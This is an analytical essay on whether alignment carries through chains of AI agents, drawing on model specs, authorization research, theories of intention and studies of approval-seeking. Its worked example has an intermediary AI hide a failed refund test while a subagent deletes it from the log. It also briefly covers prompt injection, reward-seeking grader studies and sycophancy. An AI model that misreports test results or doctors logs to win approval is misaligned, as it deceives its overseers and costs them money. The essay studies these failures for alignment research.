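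*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In the version on Anthropic's website in June 2026, Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build products on Claude), and users. Someone's role in the conversation determines which kind they are, whether they are a human or an AI.

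An AI can therefore be a principal. When one instance of Claude directs others, it is "acting as an operator and/or user for each of the Claude subagents". What the subagents send back counts as information, not instructions.

Under agency law, H becomes a principal of B as soon as A properly appoints B. Under Anthropic's role test, H seems to become B's principal only by having a role in B's conversation, and a typical subagent hears only from A. B then serves H mostly by serving A. Anthropic asks Claude to look beyond a principal's literal request to their deeper goals and unstated standards. If A's deeper goal is to help H, and B can tell that it is, B can help H by serving A well.

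If H does join the conversation, the role test can, oddly, rank A above H. If A has written B's standing instructions and H then types a message to B, a literal reading makes A the operator and H the user, and operators generally receive more trust. Anthropic softens this by saying that the order of trust isn't strict, that operators can't override certain entitlements of users, and that Claude should use judgement when roles are unclear. It also expects to give more detailed guidance about systems with several AIs.

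Suppose A tells B, "H says you can delete the tax records", and attaches an email from H. If B is Claude, it should treat instructions in the email as information to weigh, not as commands. The email is evidence of what H wants, but the order to delete comes from A and has only A's authority. Anthropic similarly doesn't let an operator give users more trust than the operator has. A therefore shouldn't be able to create an approval from H just by reporting one, and B has reason to check the report more carefully when the action is irreversible.

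If A's order seems to conflict with what H wants, B's response should depend on what is at stake. Claude should treat an operator like a fairly trusted employer, and follow an odd instruction if there could plausibly be a legitimate reason for it. Operators get less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. In the steakhouse case, this suggests B should mention the emails and then make the booking if A insists, because A may know about a guest. B would have much stronger grounds for refusing to delete records that it knows H needs.

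Whatever A wants, Anthropic wants Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, for example when a human with the proper authority tells it to stop. This resembles the arrangement in which every AI in the chain answers to a human, but the human need not be H. Anthropic adds that supporting oversight doesn't mean doing whatever an individual user says.

### OpenAI's chain of command

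In its Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by source. From highest to lowest, the levels are root (fixed rules in the Spec), system (OpenAI's adjustable rules), developer, user and guideline (defaults that context can override). Messages from AI assistants, messages from tools and quoted text all have "No Authority" unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to them.

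How much authority B should give A's handoff then depends on how the software labels it. B should give it a user's authority if it arrives as a user message, but treat it only as information if it arrives as the output of a tool. The application sets this label, so A can't raise the authority of its own message. The programmer who connects A to B therefore decides A's standing, perhaps without realising that this helps determine whom B serves.

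If A's handoff quotes H as approving the deletion, the quotation carries no authority of its own. H or the developer could change that in advance by telling B to accept A's reports of H's approval. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October version also allowed models to sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fit the user's intent and avoided unintended side effects.

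An instruction doesn't apply if it conflicts with the wording or the implied intent of a higher-level instruction, or if the model suspects that it is a mistake. Suppose H asked A to clear old files but keep anything needed for taxes, and A's handoff says to delete everything older than five years. What B should do depends on how H's request reaches it:

- If H's request ranks above A's handoff, H's request wins and B should keep the tax records.
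- If both arrive as user messages, the later one wins. That will usually be A's handoff, unless B suspects a mistake.
- If B sees only the handoff, there is nothing from H for it to conflict with.

The last case is probably common, because subagents often start without the conversation history. OpenAI notes that a model running inside a developer's application can't know whether the application has a user other than the developer.

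Other parts of the Spec apply to A. In the version of 12 September 2025, OpenAI added the principle that an agent should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. The scope covers permitted actions, subgoals and costs, so it can determine whether A may use subagents. It therefore bears on the premise that H is content for B to do the work. The same version added a section called "No other objectives", which bears on the premise that A has no wants of its own for B to serve.

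But users rarely spell out such a scope. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. Using a subagent may be one of those details, in which case A has only inferred H's agreement.

OpenAI revised the Spec again on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026, and the release notes for both revisions list no change to the chain of command. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

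### Authority that can shrink but not grow

Software can enforce limits on B even if B ignores every document. H gives A certain permissions, and A can pass on all or some of them to B but can't add any. If *P* stands for the set of actions that each is allowed to take for the task, then

*P*(B) ⊆ *P*(A) ⊆ *P*(H)

where ⊆ means "contains nothing outside". This relation is transitive, so B can't have a permission that H didn't have, however many AIs come between them. For permissions, then, checking each link really is enough.

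*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how systems decide what an agent may do. It describes authority passing from the human user through the operator, the lead agent and its subagents to the tools that carry out each action. In a well-designed system, authority stays the same or shrinks at every step. The paper also says people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it was within the authority that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. Few documented systems reliably allow all of this.

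A often has more access than H. Suppose an intern asks a company's AI assistant what everyone in the department earns. The assistant has access to the payroll system and lends that access to a subagent. The payroll system accepts the credential and returns the salaries. B has no more authority than A, but both have used authority that the intern never had. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. The same risk arises whenever delegation is transitive, because the service at the end of a chain can identify the agent making the request but not necessarily who sent it.

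Surapani and colleagues conclude that systems should check every use of a tool as it happens. Besides confirming that B has a credential, the system must establish whose authority B is using, for what task, and through which handoffs. They see prompt injection, in which an AI mistakes text planted in a web page or email for an instruction, as a variant of the same problem, because the person who planted the text is using H's authority.

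Narrowing each subagent's permissions also doesn't limit what the subagents do together. If H lets A spend $200 and A gives each of five subagents a limit of $50, every limit is lower than A's, but together the subagents can spend $250. A shared budget would fix this example. Combinations of information are harder to limit. One subagent may be allowed to read a confidential file and another to send emails, and the file can leak by email only if the first passes it to the second. Surapani and colleagues say the main unresolved gaps are limits on what subagents can do together and enforcement while agents are running.

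Authority can also be hard to trace afterwards. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) points out that ordinary logs record what an agent did but not which delegation it was acting under. The paper's own example doesn't quite work, because its two ways of assigning six actions to two delegations are identical. But suppose H asks A to tidy the shared drive and also to prepare a tax return. A log may show that B opened the tax records but not which job B was doing.

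They propose routing tool calls through a gateway that tags each action with an identifier for its delegation, and recording which delegations led to others. H could then look up everything A's subagents did under a single request.

### Authority without the right intent

These mechanisms preserve H's authority along a chain, but not H's intent. If H gives A permission to delete anything on the shared drive, and A gives B permission to delete only files more than five years old, authority has narrowed as it should. B can then delete the tax records without exceeding its permissions, and a perfect log would trace the deletion back to H's request. Mishra and Sharad say that their system is "not an intent verifier", and that it attributes unintended actions to a delegation just as it does intended ones.

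B can also do what H wants while exceeding its authority, for example if it notices the mistake and restores the records from a backup it has no permission to use. Staying within its authority and doing what H wants are therefore independent, although limits on authority do limit the damage. If B can delete files only from the shared drive, it can't delete H's photographs from somewhere else, whatever it is trying to do.

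Google DeepMind's framework for delegation treats transferring authority and conveying intent separately. Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, sets clear roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear, and establishes trust between the parties. By this standard, a handoff that grants the right permissions but doesn't explain the task's purpose is incomplete.

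How much A needs to explain depends on the task. If software can check the result, as with a mathematical proof, A may not need to trust B at all. If success is a matter of taste, as with a logo, Tomašev and colleagues expect that a human will typically have to say what they value and give feedback on several drafts. Limiting B's permissions does little to help with such tasks, because B can stay within them and still produce a logo the human dislikes.

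B must also be willing to object. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where a steep gradient, meaning a large difference in rank or experience, can stop a junior crew member from speaking up and lead the senior one to give instructions that are too brief. They suggest that AI subagents may be reluctant to object because they tend to flatter and follow instructions. Yet they also recommend a steeper gradient for tasks with irreversible effects, when B's objections would be most valuable. A system could have a steep gradient and still let B object if B needed A's permission to act but not to raise a concern.

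Narrow permissions can even make it harder for B to serve H. A cautious developer would give a subagent that books restaurants access to H's calendar but not to H's email. This protects H's privacy, but if H has mentioned giving up meat only in an email, B won't know. Broader access would help, but Tomašev and colleagues recognise that tasks that need a lot of context expose more private information. If A knows the relevant facts, it can reduce the conflict by passing them on ("H is a vegetarian") without giving B access to the emails. Researchers have also begun to test comparing B's actions with H's original request as well as with B's permissions.

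## Whether an AI intermediary has definite intentions to serve

A can explain the purpose of a task to B only if A has a purpose. More generally, "B is trying to do what A wants" is clearly true or clearly false only if A wants something. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano concedes some doubt about applying words such as "intention" and "motive" to an AI. That doubt therefore affects both links of a chain, though he expected further research to reveal a more precise concept behind his definition.

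A's standing instructions don't settle whether A has definite intentions. A may have instructions to help the user, but an AI can have a goal written into its program or prompt without trying to achieve it. Determining what A is trying to do requires an account of what an intention is.

### Intentions as useful predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict how something will behave. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, the design stance uses what the thing's makers built it to do, and the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a post written as a dialogue with Claude, Jan Kulveit uses these stances to decide whether a group counts as an agent. Claude suggests, and Kulveit agrees, that it may be more useful to treat an ant colony as trying to survive and protect its queen than to follow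 every ant, but that treating a random crowd as an agent wouldn't help much.

The same approach works for a single AI. Suppose H asks A to get a report ready for Monday's committee meeting. The report has ten pages of text and a four-page appendix of figures. A sends B the message "cut the report to ten pages". Nobody could predict this message from the physics of computer chips. Someone who knew that A's developers built it to divide up work would expect a handoff, but not this particular one. The message makes more sense if A believes the committee members are busy and wants them to be able to finish the report.

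On this account, A has that intention if attributing it to A is a good way to predict what A does. But another attribution might predict A's behavior equally well. The committee may have a ten-page limit, and an AI that only wanted to meet the limit would have sent the same message. One could test this by showing A a draft that fits all fourteen pages into ten with smaller type. An AI concerned about busy readers would probably reject it, while one concerned about the limit would accept it. If no such test distinguishes the two attributions, the account gives no reason to prefer either.

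### A test based on removing the reason

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a more exact definition. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that action were also certain to cause the outcome. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if something else were going to destroy it.

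Stated formally, let π be the agent's actual policy, π′ an alternative it could have followed, and *Y* a set of outcomes. EU stands for expected utility, which is how well the agent expects to do by its own standards. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with *Y* turning out as it would under π)

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the same condition. The requirement for a smallest set keeps side effects out. The full definition also picks out the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome.

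Suppose A scores 10 if the committee members can finish the report, which they can't do at its present length, and loses 1 for using a subagent. Sending the handoff scores 9 and doing nothing scores 0. If the members were going to finish the report anyway, doing nothing would score 10, making it at least as good as sending the handoff. A therefore intends them to finish it. The handoff also reduces the printing bill, but if the bill were going to fall anyway, doing nothing would still score 0, so A doesn't intend to save on printing.

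A can also have two aims. If it scores another 10 for meeting the page limit, sending the handoff scores 19. Doing nothing scores 10 if only one of the two results would happen anyway and 20 if both would, so A intends both together. A's intentions are definite in this case, and B should try to serve both.

What an agent intends also depends on what it believes. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend this, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, A can have B delete the appendix without intending to hide the figures the committee will vote on, if A doesn't know the appendix contains them.

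### Testing for intentions from the outside

Nobody can look up A's scores or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also propose a version of the definition that uses only behaviour. An observer changes the situation so that the outcome will happen anyway, then checks whether the agent acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for its goals after such a change, and only changes its behaviour when it gains by doing so. To test A, one could tell it that the committee has dropped the page limit and see whether it still sends the handoff.

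This kind of test can separate aims that look the same in normal use. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the far right of each level, and an AI trained on these levels seemed to be going there for the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going there. An AI trained with coins in many different places did change course to collect them.

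Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to seek emergency help. It recommended the aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, which is evidence that it had intended the user to get help.

Another trial is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, since it refused once the user already had that knowledge. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which fit GPT-4's behaviour. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with the explosive until the user named it, in which case it taught the user unintentionally. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the new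 wording changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm, in which case it may have taught the user intentionally.

The second explanation makes A's intentions harder to discover, because telling A that the page limit is gone may change what A is trying to do as well as what it knows. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how closely language models act like the agents in their theory, which use a causal model of their surroundings and respond optimally to changes.

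### When each agent has an intention but the pair does not

Kulveit hopes for a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, in which a company and its employees would be the same type of object. A commenter on Kulveit's post proposed a toy model in which an agent's choice shows an intention if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make that choice the single best one.

The commenter applied this test to matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. The first player wins if the results match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both toss a coin.

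Each player's choice passes the test. The first player might believe that the second will play the opposite of any definite choice. Choosing heads or tails would then always lose, while tossing the coin would win half the time, so tossing is the single best choice. The second player might likewise believe that the first will copy any definite choice.

Now treat the pair as one agent that decides what both players do. If both toss, each of the four possible results has a probability of ¼, so the value to the pair is

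¼*u*(HH) + ¼*u*(HT) + ¼*u*(TH) + ¼*u*(TT)

where *u*(HH) is the value of two heads, and so on. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, and the pair could get its favourite result for certain by choosing heads or tails for each player. Tossing both coins is therefore never the single best choice, whatever the pair prefers. Each player has an intention, but the pair has none. If both players choose heads instead, the pair does have one, because it might value two heads above everything else.

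This shows that a group of agents with intentions need not have an intention of its own. Christiano was willing to ask what a chain as a whole is trying to do. On the commenter's test, that question may have no answer for the chain even if it has one for A and for B.

But the example isn't a counterexample to transitivity, which is about whether B serves H. In matching pennies, neither player works for the other or for anyone else. We also can't infer what the players want from what the pair intends. Suppose the second player wrongly expects the first to play tails, and so chooses heads so that the coins will differ. If the first player also chooses heads, the pair can count as wanting two heads, which the second player was trying to avoid.

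Kulveit suggests that a single AI may similarly contain parts that track different objectives, such as being helpful and being harmless. Each part of A could then have a clear aim while A as a whole has none. Another commenter doubted that this is a useful way to think about AI systems. They expected the components to have different abilities and tendencies without behaving much like agents.

The commenter's test is also very easy to pass. A's handoff is the best choice both for an AI that wants the report to be readable and for one that wants to meet the page limit. The test can therefore show that A's behaviour fits *some* intention, but not which one. Observing A in more situations would narrow the possibilities if A behaves consistently.

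### How consistent language models are

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether each of 23 language models has preferences consistent enough to form a single ranking. They used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and repeatedly asked each model which of two events it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

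A model that prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x* has no consistent ranking of the three. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three contained such a cycle. Random answers would produce a cycle in 25% of sets.

The rankings also remained strongly correlated when Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with spelling mistakes and unusual punctuation, with different phrasings, and with different labels for the two options. Placing the questions after long passages of unrelated programming work made little difference. When the researchers followed seven events through ten stages of such a passage, the trend lines for GPT-4o mini had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3.

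Larger models also seemed to value some things as means to others, which is closer to having an intention. In 20 scenarios with two starting points, each of which could lead to a good or a bad result, the models' preferences between the starting points largely reflected where each was likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

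These results are good evidence against the view that language models have no stable preferences. They are much weaker evidence that A means something definite by a handoff, because a preference for less poverty over a kayak doesn't determine why A wants a ten-page report. Combining answers from both orders of the options can also hide inconsistency, since a model that always picks the first option will appear indifferent. And stable preferences didn't always guide the models' choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they valued most only somewhat more than 60% of the time.

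In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks and found less consistency. They generally gave each model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into bias (errors it makes consistently) and variance (errors that differ between attempts). They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

For programming tasks, they recorded which automated tests the model's code passed. Suppose there are four tests and the code always fails exactly one. If it fails the same test every time, all of the error is bias and the error-incoherence is 0. If it fails a random test each time, it fails any given test a quarter of the time. The squared bias is then 0.25² = 0.0625 and the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which is 75% of the total error of 0.25.

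The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. On all of these tasks, the models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which might explain some of this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally successful. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest. Combining several attempts reduced the error-incoherence.

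A model can have a settled aim and still make inconsistent errors, just as a darts player can aim at the bullseye every time and hit a different part of the board with each throw. The answers to open-ended safety questions are more relevant because they describe what the model would do. These answers also varied more when models reasoned for longer, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently almost every time.

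The two papers are compatible, because a model can have stable general preferences and still be inconsistent about what it is trying to achieve in a particular long task. An intermediary often writes its handoffs in the middle of such a task. But neither paper studied handoffs, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

A more direct experiment would stop A just before it writes a handoff, run it from that point 30 times, and test each run by removing possible reasons for the handoff. A might drop the handoff in some runs when the committee has no page limit, and in others when the members have plenty of time to read. This would suggest that A's purpose isn't settled before it writes the message. Each run might still have a definite purpose, and B receives a handoff from only one run.

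### When several readings fit equally well

If A has a definite intention but B can't tell what it is, B can find out by asking. But if several readings of A's intention fit equally well with everything A does and would do, A's answer might create an intention instead of reporting one. Even A's aim, as distinct from its instruction or what it would want if it were better informed, may be unsettled in this way.

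Suppose that three readings fit the message "cut the report to ten pages" equally well:

- **Quick to read.** A wants the committee members to have less to read.
- **Within the limit.** A wants to meet the ten-page limit without losing any content.
- **Main text only.** A wants the ten pages of main text to go to the committee unchanged, without the appendix.

The table shows whether B does what A wants on each reading.

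| What B does | Quick to read | Within the limit | Main text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses smaller type | No | Yes | No |
| Deletes the appendix | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shortens the main text to six pages and keeps the appendix | Yes | No | No |
| Moves the appendix to a separate file | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only moving the appendix is definitely what A wants. For the other three actions, there is no fact about whether B does what A wants, because the answer depends on which reading we choose, and nothing about A settles that choice. Some philosophers treat vague words the same way. A man is definitely bald if he counts as bald on every reasonable way of drawing the line, and it is indeterminate whether he is bald if he counts as bald on only some of them.

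Likewise, the whole chain is definitely aligned only if it is aligned on every reading that fits the evidence. On all three readings above, A is sincerely trying to help H. But if the evidence fit just as well with A wanting to get the job over with, it would be indeterminate whether A was aligned with H, whatever B did.

It seems that B can try to do "whatever A wants" even if A wants nothing definite, just as people can look for treasure that doesn't exist. So B may still count as aligned with A on the *de dicto* reading. But then B can't be right about what A wants, and B's being right about this was one of the four premises needed to conclude that H wants the particular thing B is trying to do.

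H can still get a good result when A's intentions are indefinite. Suppose H wants the committee members to be able to finish the report before they vote and to have the figures at hand. Moving the appendix or shortening the main text would achieve this, even though it is indeterminate whether A wants the text shortened. When B can't ask, it makes sense for B to look for an action that fits every reading of what A wants, as moving the appendix does. If there isn't one, B can choose an action that is easy to undo, as in the steakhouse case.

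### Whether B needs A's intentions at all

A natural reply is that B needs only the text of the task and H's original request, even if A has no definite intentions. Courts regularly apply laws that hundreds of legislators supported for different reasons, and they can often do so without working out what the legislature as a whole was trying to achieve. B could treat A's handoff the same way.

This works well for tasks that the text fully specifies. If A asks B to convert a file to PDF, B can do it correctly whatever A's reasons are, even if A has none. H's request can also settle many cases that the handoff leaves open. If B knows that H wants the members to finish the report and have the figures at hand, it can rule out the smaller type and the deleted appendix without knowing anything about A's intentions.

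But "cut the report to ten pages" was already unclear, and B often doesn't see H's request. A may also have learned something that is in neither text. H might not know about the ten-page limit, while A found it on the committee's website and did not mention it. If B relies only on the two texts, it could keep all fourteen pages and add a summary, and the committee would reject the report.

Anyone who makes this reply also gives up the argument it was meant to defend. If B chooses between readings by asking what H wants, B's service to H no longer depends on its service to A. The chain may well be aligned, but that would be because B is aligned with H directly, not because A is aligned with H and B with A.

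A more modest version of the reply is more convincing. A can write the purpose into the handoff, for example "cut the report to ten pages so that the members can finish it before the vote, and keep the figures available". This gives B something definite to aim at, even if A had no settled purpose before it wrote the sentence. H can also check a written purpose much more easily than A's intentions.

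H's own wishes may not be settled either, since H may never have thought about whether the committee needs the figures. But H is entitled to decide. If B or A asks and H says to keep the figures, the chain should keep them, even if H had no view before. An answer that A makes up on the spot doesn't have that authority unless H has left the choice to A.

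## Intermediaries that want the human's approval

An intermediary can also have a definite intention other than the one H hopes for. Suppose A is approval-seeking, meaning that it aims for the approval of its principal, H, rather than for what H wants. A will usually behave well, because good work is often the easiest way to win approval.

This suggests another counterexample to transitivity. Suppose A works hard for H in order to win H's approval, and B sincerely helps A get what it wants. So if something goes wrong, B helps A look good, even if that means hiding the problem from H. H can then be deceived even though each link seems aligned.

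### A failed test

Suppose H runs an online shop and asks A to rebuild the checkout page and report whether it is ready to launch. A has B run 40 tests. One fails because the new page pays some refunds twice. A can report the failure, or it can mention only the 39 tests that passed.

H rates each report out of 10. H would give an honest report a 6 and one that reports no faults a 9, but would give A a 0 if H discovered that A had hidden a failure. If H knows about the fault, H fixes it, launches a day late and makes $800. If H doesn't know, H launches immediately and loses $2,000 before having any chance to notice the fault.

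If A leaves out the failure without B's help, H has a 40% chance of finding it in the test log. A's average rating would then be 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, which is less than 6, so A does better by being honest. But if B also removes the failed test from the log, H's chance of finding the failure falls to 10%.

| | A's average rating | H's result |
|---|---|---|
| A reports the failure | 6 | $800 |
| A hides it alone | 5.4 | −$2,000 |
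| A hides it with B's help | **8.1** | −$2,000 |

A gains from hiding the failure only if the chance of discovery is below one third. Without B, A's wish for approval would have kept it honest. B's help makes the deception worthwhile, so the outcome for H gets worse as B gets better at serving A.

In the shopping trip, B had never heard of H. Here B may think about H a great deal, including which pages H will read and what H would find suspicious. Telling B about H therefore doesn't help unless B also cares about what H wants.

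### Whether this is a counterexample

Under the definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, A isn't intent-aligned with H, however well it has behaved in the past, because it is trying to get a high rating rather than to do what H wants. The shopping trip is still a counterexample to transitivity, but the failed test isn't, because the first premise is false in that case.

H is hoping for good news about a checkout page that works. This doesn't mean H wants to approve of the report even if the page is broken, just as someone who hires a builder doesn't want to be pleased with a house that leaks.

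A more realistic A might sincerely try to get the shop working and also want praise. If the sincere effort is enough for A to count as aligned, this case again shows why the argument must assume that A has no other wants of its own for B to serve.

Developers can't observe A's motives directly, so they may prefer to define an AI as aligned if it does what its principal wants in tests. Suppose they check every log during testing. A would get 0 for hiding a failure, so it reports every failure and passes its tests. To test B, the developers write messages as if from A, including one that asks B to remove a failed test from the log. B removes it and so passes its test as A's subagent, but H doesn't want failed tests removed. On this definition, A is aligned with H and B is aligned with A, but B isn't aligned with H, so transitivity fails.

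The result is different if the developers only test A and B together. A never asks B to hide anything while every log is being checked, so B also passes as an agent of H. Both premises and the conclusion are then true, but H is deceived as soon as the checking stops. A definition based on tests can therefore count the whole chain as aligned without protecting H.

The tests cover only cases in which A's aim and H's wishes lead to the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AIs that seek the approval of a *grader*, the automated process that scores an AI's work. Such an AI behaves exactly like an intent-aligned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell an approval-seeking A from an intent-aligned one, testers need a case in which A believes it can get a better rating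 by doing something H doesn't want.

### Wanting approval for a further reason

A might want approval only as a sign that it has served H well. It would then gain nothing by hiding a fault to get a good rating, just as a doctor who wants patients to recover gains nothing by talking them into saying they feel better. This A is trying to do what H wants, so it is aligned by Christiano's definition.

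It can still produce a real counterexample. Suppose A tells B, "Finish the report. The goal is for H to be happy with it." A means that H should be happy because the page works, but B takes the goal literally and removes the failed test. As in the restaurant mix-up, B has made an honest mistake about what A wants, so both links are aligned but B isn't trying to do what H wants.

An AI can also want approval as a means to something H doesn't care about. Højmark and colleagues distinguish AIs that want approval for its own sake from those that want it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to themselves. Both kinds look the same while someone is watching. The second kind has no reason to keep pleasing H once H can no longer affect its goal, and B would then help it pursue that goal.

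Finally, A might want the approval H *would* give if H knew everything A knows. H would then know about the failed test, so hiding it would earn 0 however unlikely H is to discover it in practice. A therefore reports the failure. B also has a reason to mention the failure if A has overlooked it, because this helps A do what an informed H would approve of.

This is close to wanting what H wants, but not quite the same. If H's rating covers only A's own conduct, A might give the riskiest part of the job to B with a careful warning. An informed H could approve of everything A did and still end up with a broken checkout page.

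"Fully informed" is also hard to define. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes Christiano's version, in which an AI chooses the action its operator would consider best "upon reflection". To make that exact, we would have to define reflection. Christiano worried elsewhere that people who thought for a very long time might come to care about different things, and suggested that their opinion after a few hours at a desk would be a safer guide.

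### Christiano's approval-directed agents

In the essay *Approval-directed agents*, Christiano proposed using approval as the basis of a safe AI. He imagines a human, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

The essay, which dates from 2014, gives several reasons to think this is safer than giving an AI a goal:

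- **Mistakes do less damage.** An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from its developers. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, but it won't work against him.
- **Developers can correct the design.** Arthur will help to change its own way of making decisions if Hugh would approve of that.
- **Hugh doesn't have to judge the whole future.** Developers can start with a simple AI and an ordinary human overseer, then improve both together.

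Like a corrigible AI, Arthur doesn't need to understand people very well. Christiano argues in Arbital's *Act based agents* that an AI needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed.

Arthur, unlike A, has no reason to hide the failed test. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains the difference in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026), drawing on work by Abram Demski. An AI that tries to maximise a person's *later* evaluation has a reason to manipulate that person. An AI that evaluates its plans by the person's *current* judgement doesn't, because the person would reject a plan to trick them into approving. In the shop example, H would later give the spotless report a 9, but would now give a very low rating to the plan of deleting a failed test to get it.

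Byrnes compares this to pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval but wouldn't fake honesty to get it, even if he was sure Hugh would be fooled. Imagining how appalled Hugh would be at the trick puts him off. Byrnes takes the example as evidence that a highly intelligent mind could work this way, but doesn't know whether it offers a route to safe AI.

The same idea could work along a chain. Suppose B suggests deleting the failed test from the log and A must rate the suggestion. Rating is one of A's actions, and H would disapprove if A endorsed the deletion, so A gives it a low rating and B leaves the log alone. This works only if A sees what B is planning and correctly predicts H's view of it.

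### Objections to approval as a target

Nobody can rate every plan an AI considers, so in practice the AI has to rely on a learned model of the person. Byrnes asks what happens when that model differs from the real person. In the comments, Wei Dai objects that if imagined approval diverges from what is actually good, nothing corrects the divergence.

The AI is also limited by what the person understands. Christiano acknowledges that an approval-directed chess player would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, not the ones that really are. Byrnes considers this a serious problem for an AI meant to invent new technology, since its overseer may not even understand the terms in its plans. In the shop, H may not know whether ignoring a test that fails only occasionally is reasonable.

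How the person gives ratings also matters. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur does it. To prevent this, Hugh could rate driving onto a collapsing bridge far below taking an unnecessary detour.

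A commenter raised a stranger problem. If a very powerful computer simulated Hugh rating every possible course of action, the highest-rated one might be one whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving. A reply noted that the harm would then come from describing the plan to Hugh, not from carrying it out. That is somewhat reassuring for the real Hugh, but Arthur would still be choosing a plan for a bad reason. Christiano's essay suggests that Arthur should also decide *how to think* by asking what Hugh would approve of, so that Arthur wouldn't look for errors in Hugh's ratings. The commenter expected this to move the errors down a level rather than remove them.

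Finally, a system can fail to be approval-directed even if all its parts are. Christiano pointed out that a system built from approval-directed parts may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. He considered this an advantage, since it could make the system more capable than Hugh. In a delegation chain it is also a risk. H might approve when B sets aside tests that give inconsistent results, and when A summarises only the remaining tests. Together, these steps could hide the refund fault even if no one proposed hiding it.

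### Whether current models seek approval

One sign of approval-seeking is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that a sycophantic agent may also build a user's mistake into its plan, or filter its tools' output so that the user sees only information that fits their view.

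*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how six models responded to additional turns, feedback and opportunities to reconsider. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave in to the user 17.3% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the others. Truth bias, the tendency to accept statements as true, increased by about 11 percentage points in both groups, from 49.7% to 61.0% for reasoning models and from 69.8% to 80.8% for the others. The paper predicts larger effects in agents that also use tools and plan.

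A model that gives in to a user may want approval, or it may reasonably be taking the user's disagreement as evidence that it made a mistake. To find out which, researchers have to change what the model believes will win approval and see whether its behaviour changes.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this for graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents claimed that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The direction in which the coding style changes between the two copies shows whether the model follows the grader or users.

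The researchers had to set the two parties against each other because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference often assumed that others shared it. To check the method, they trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

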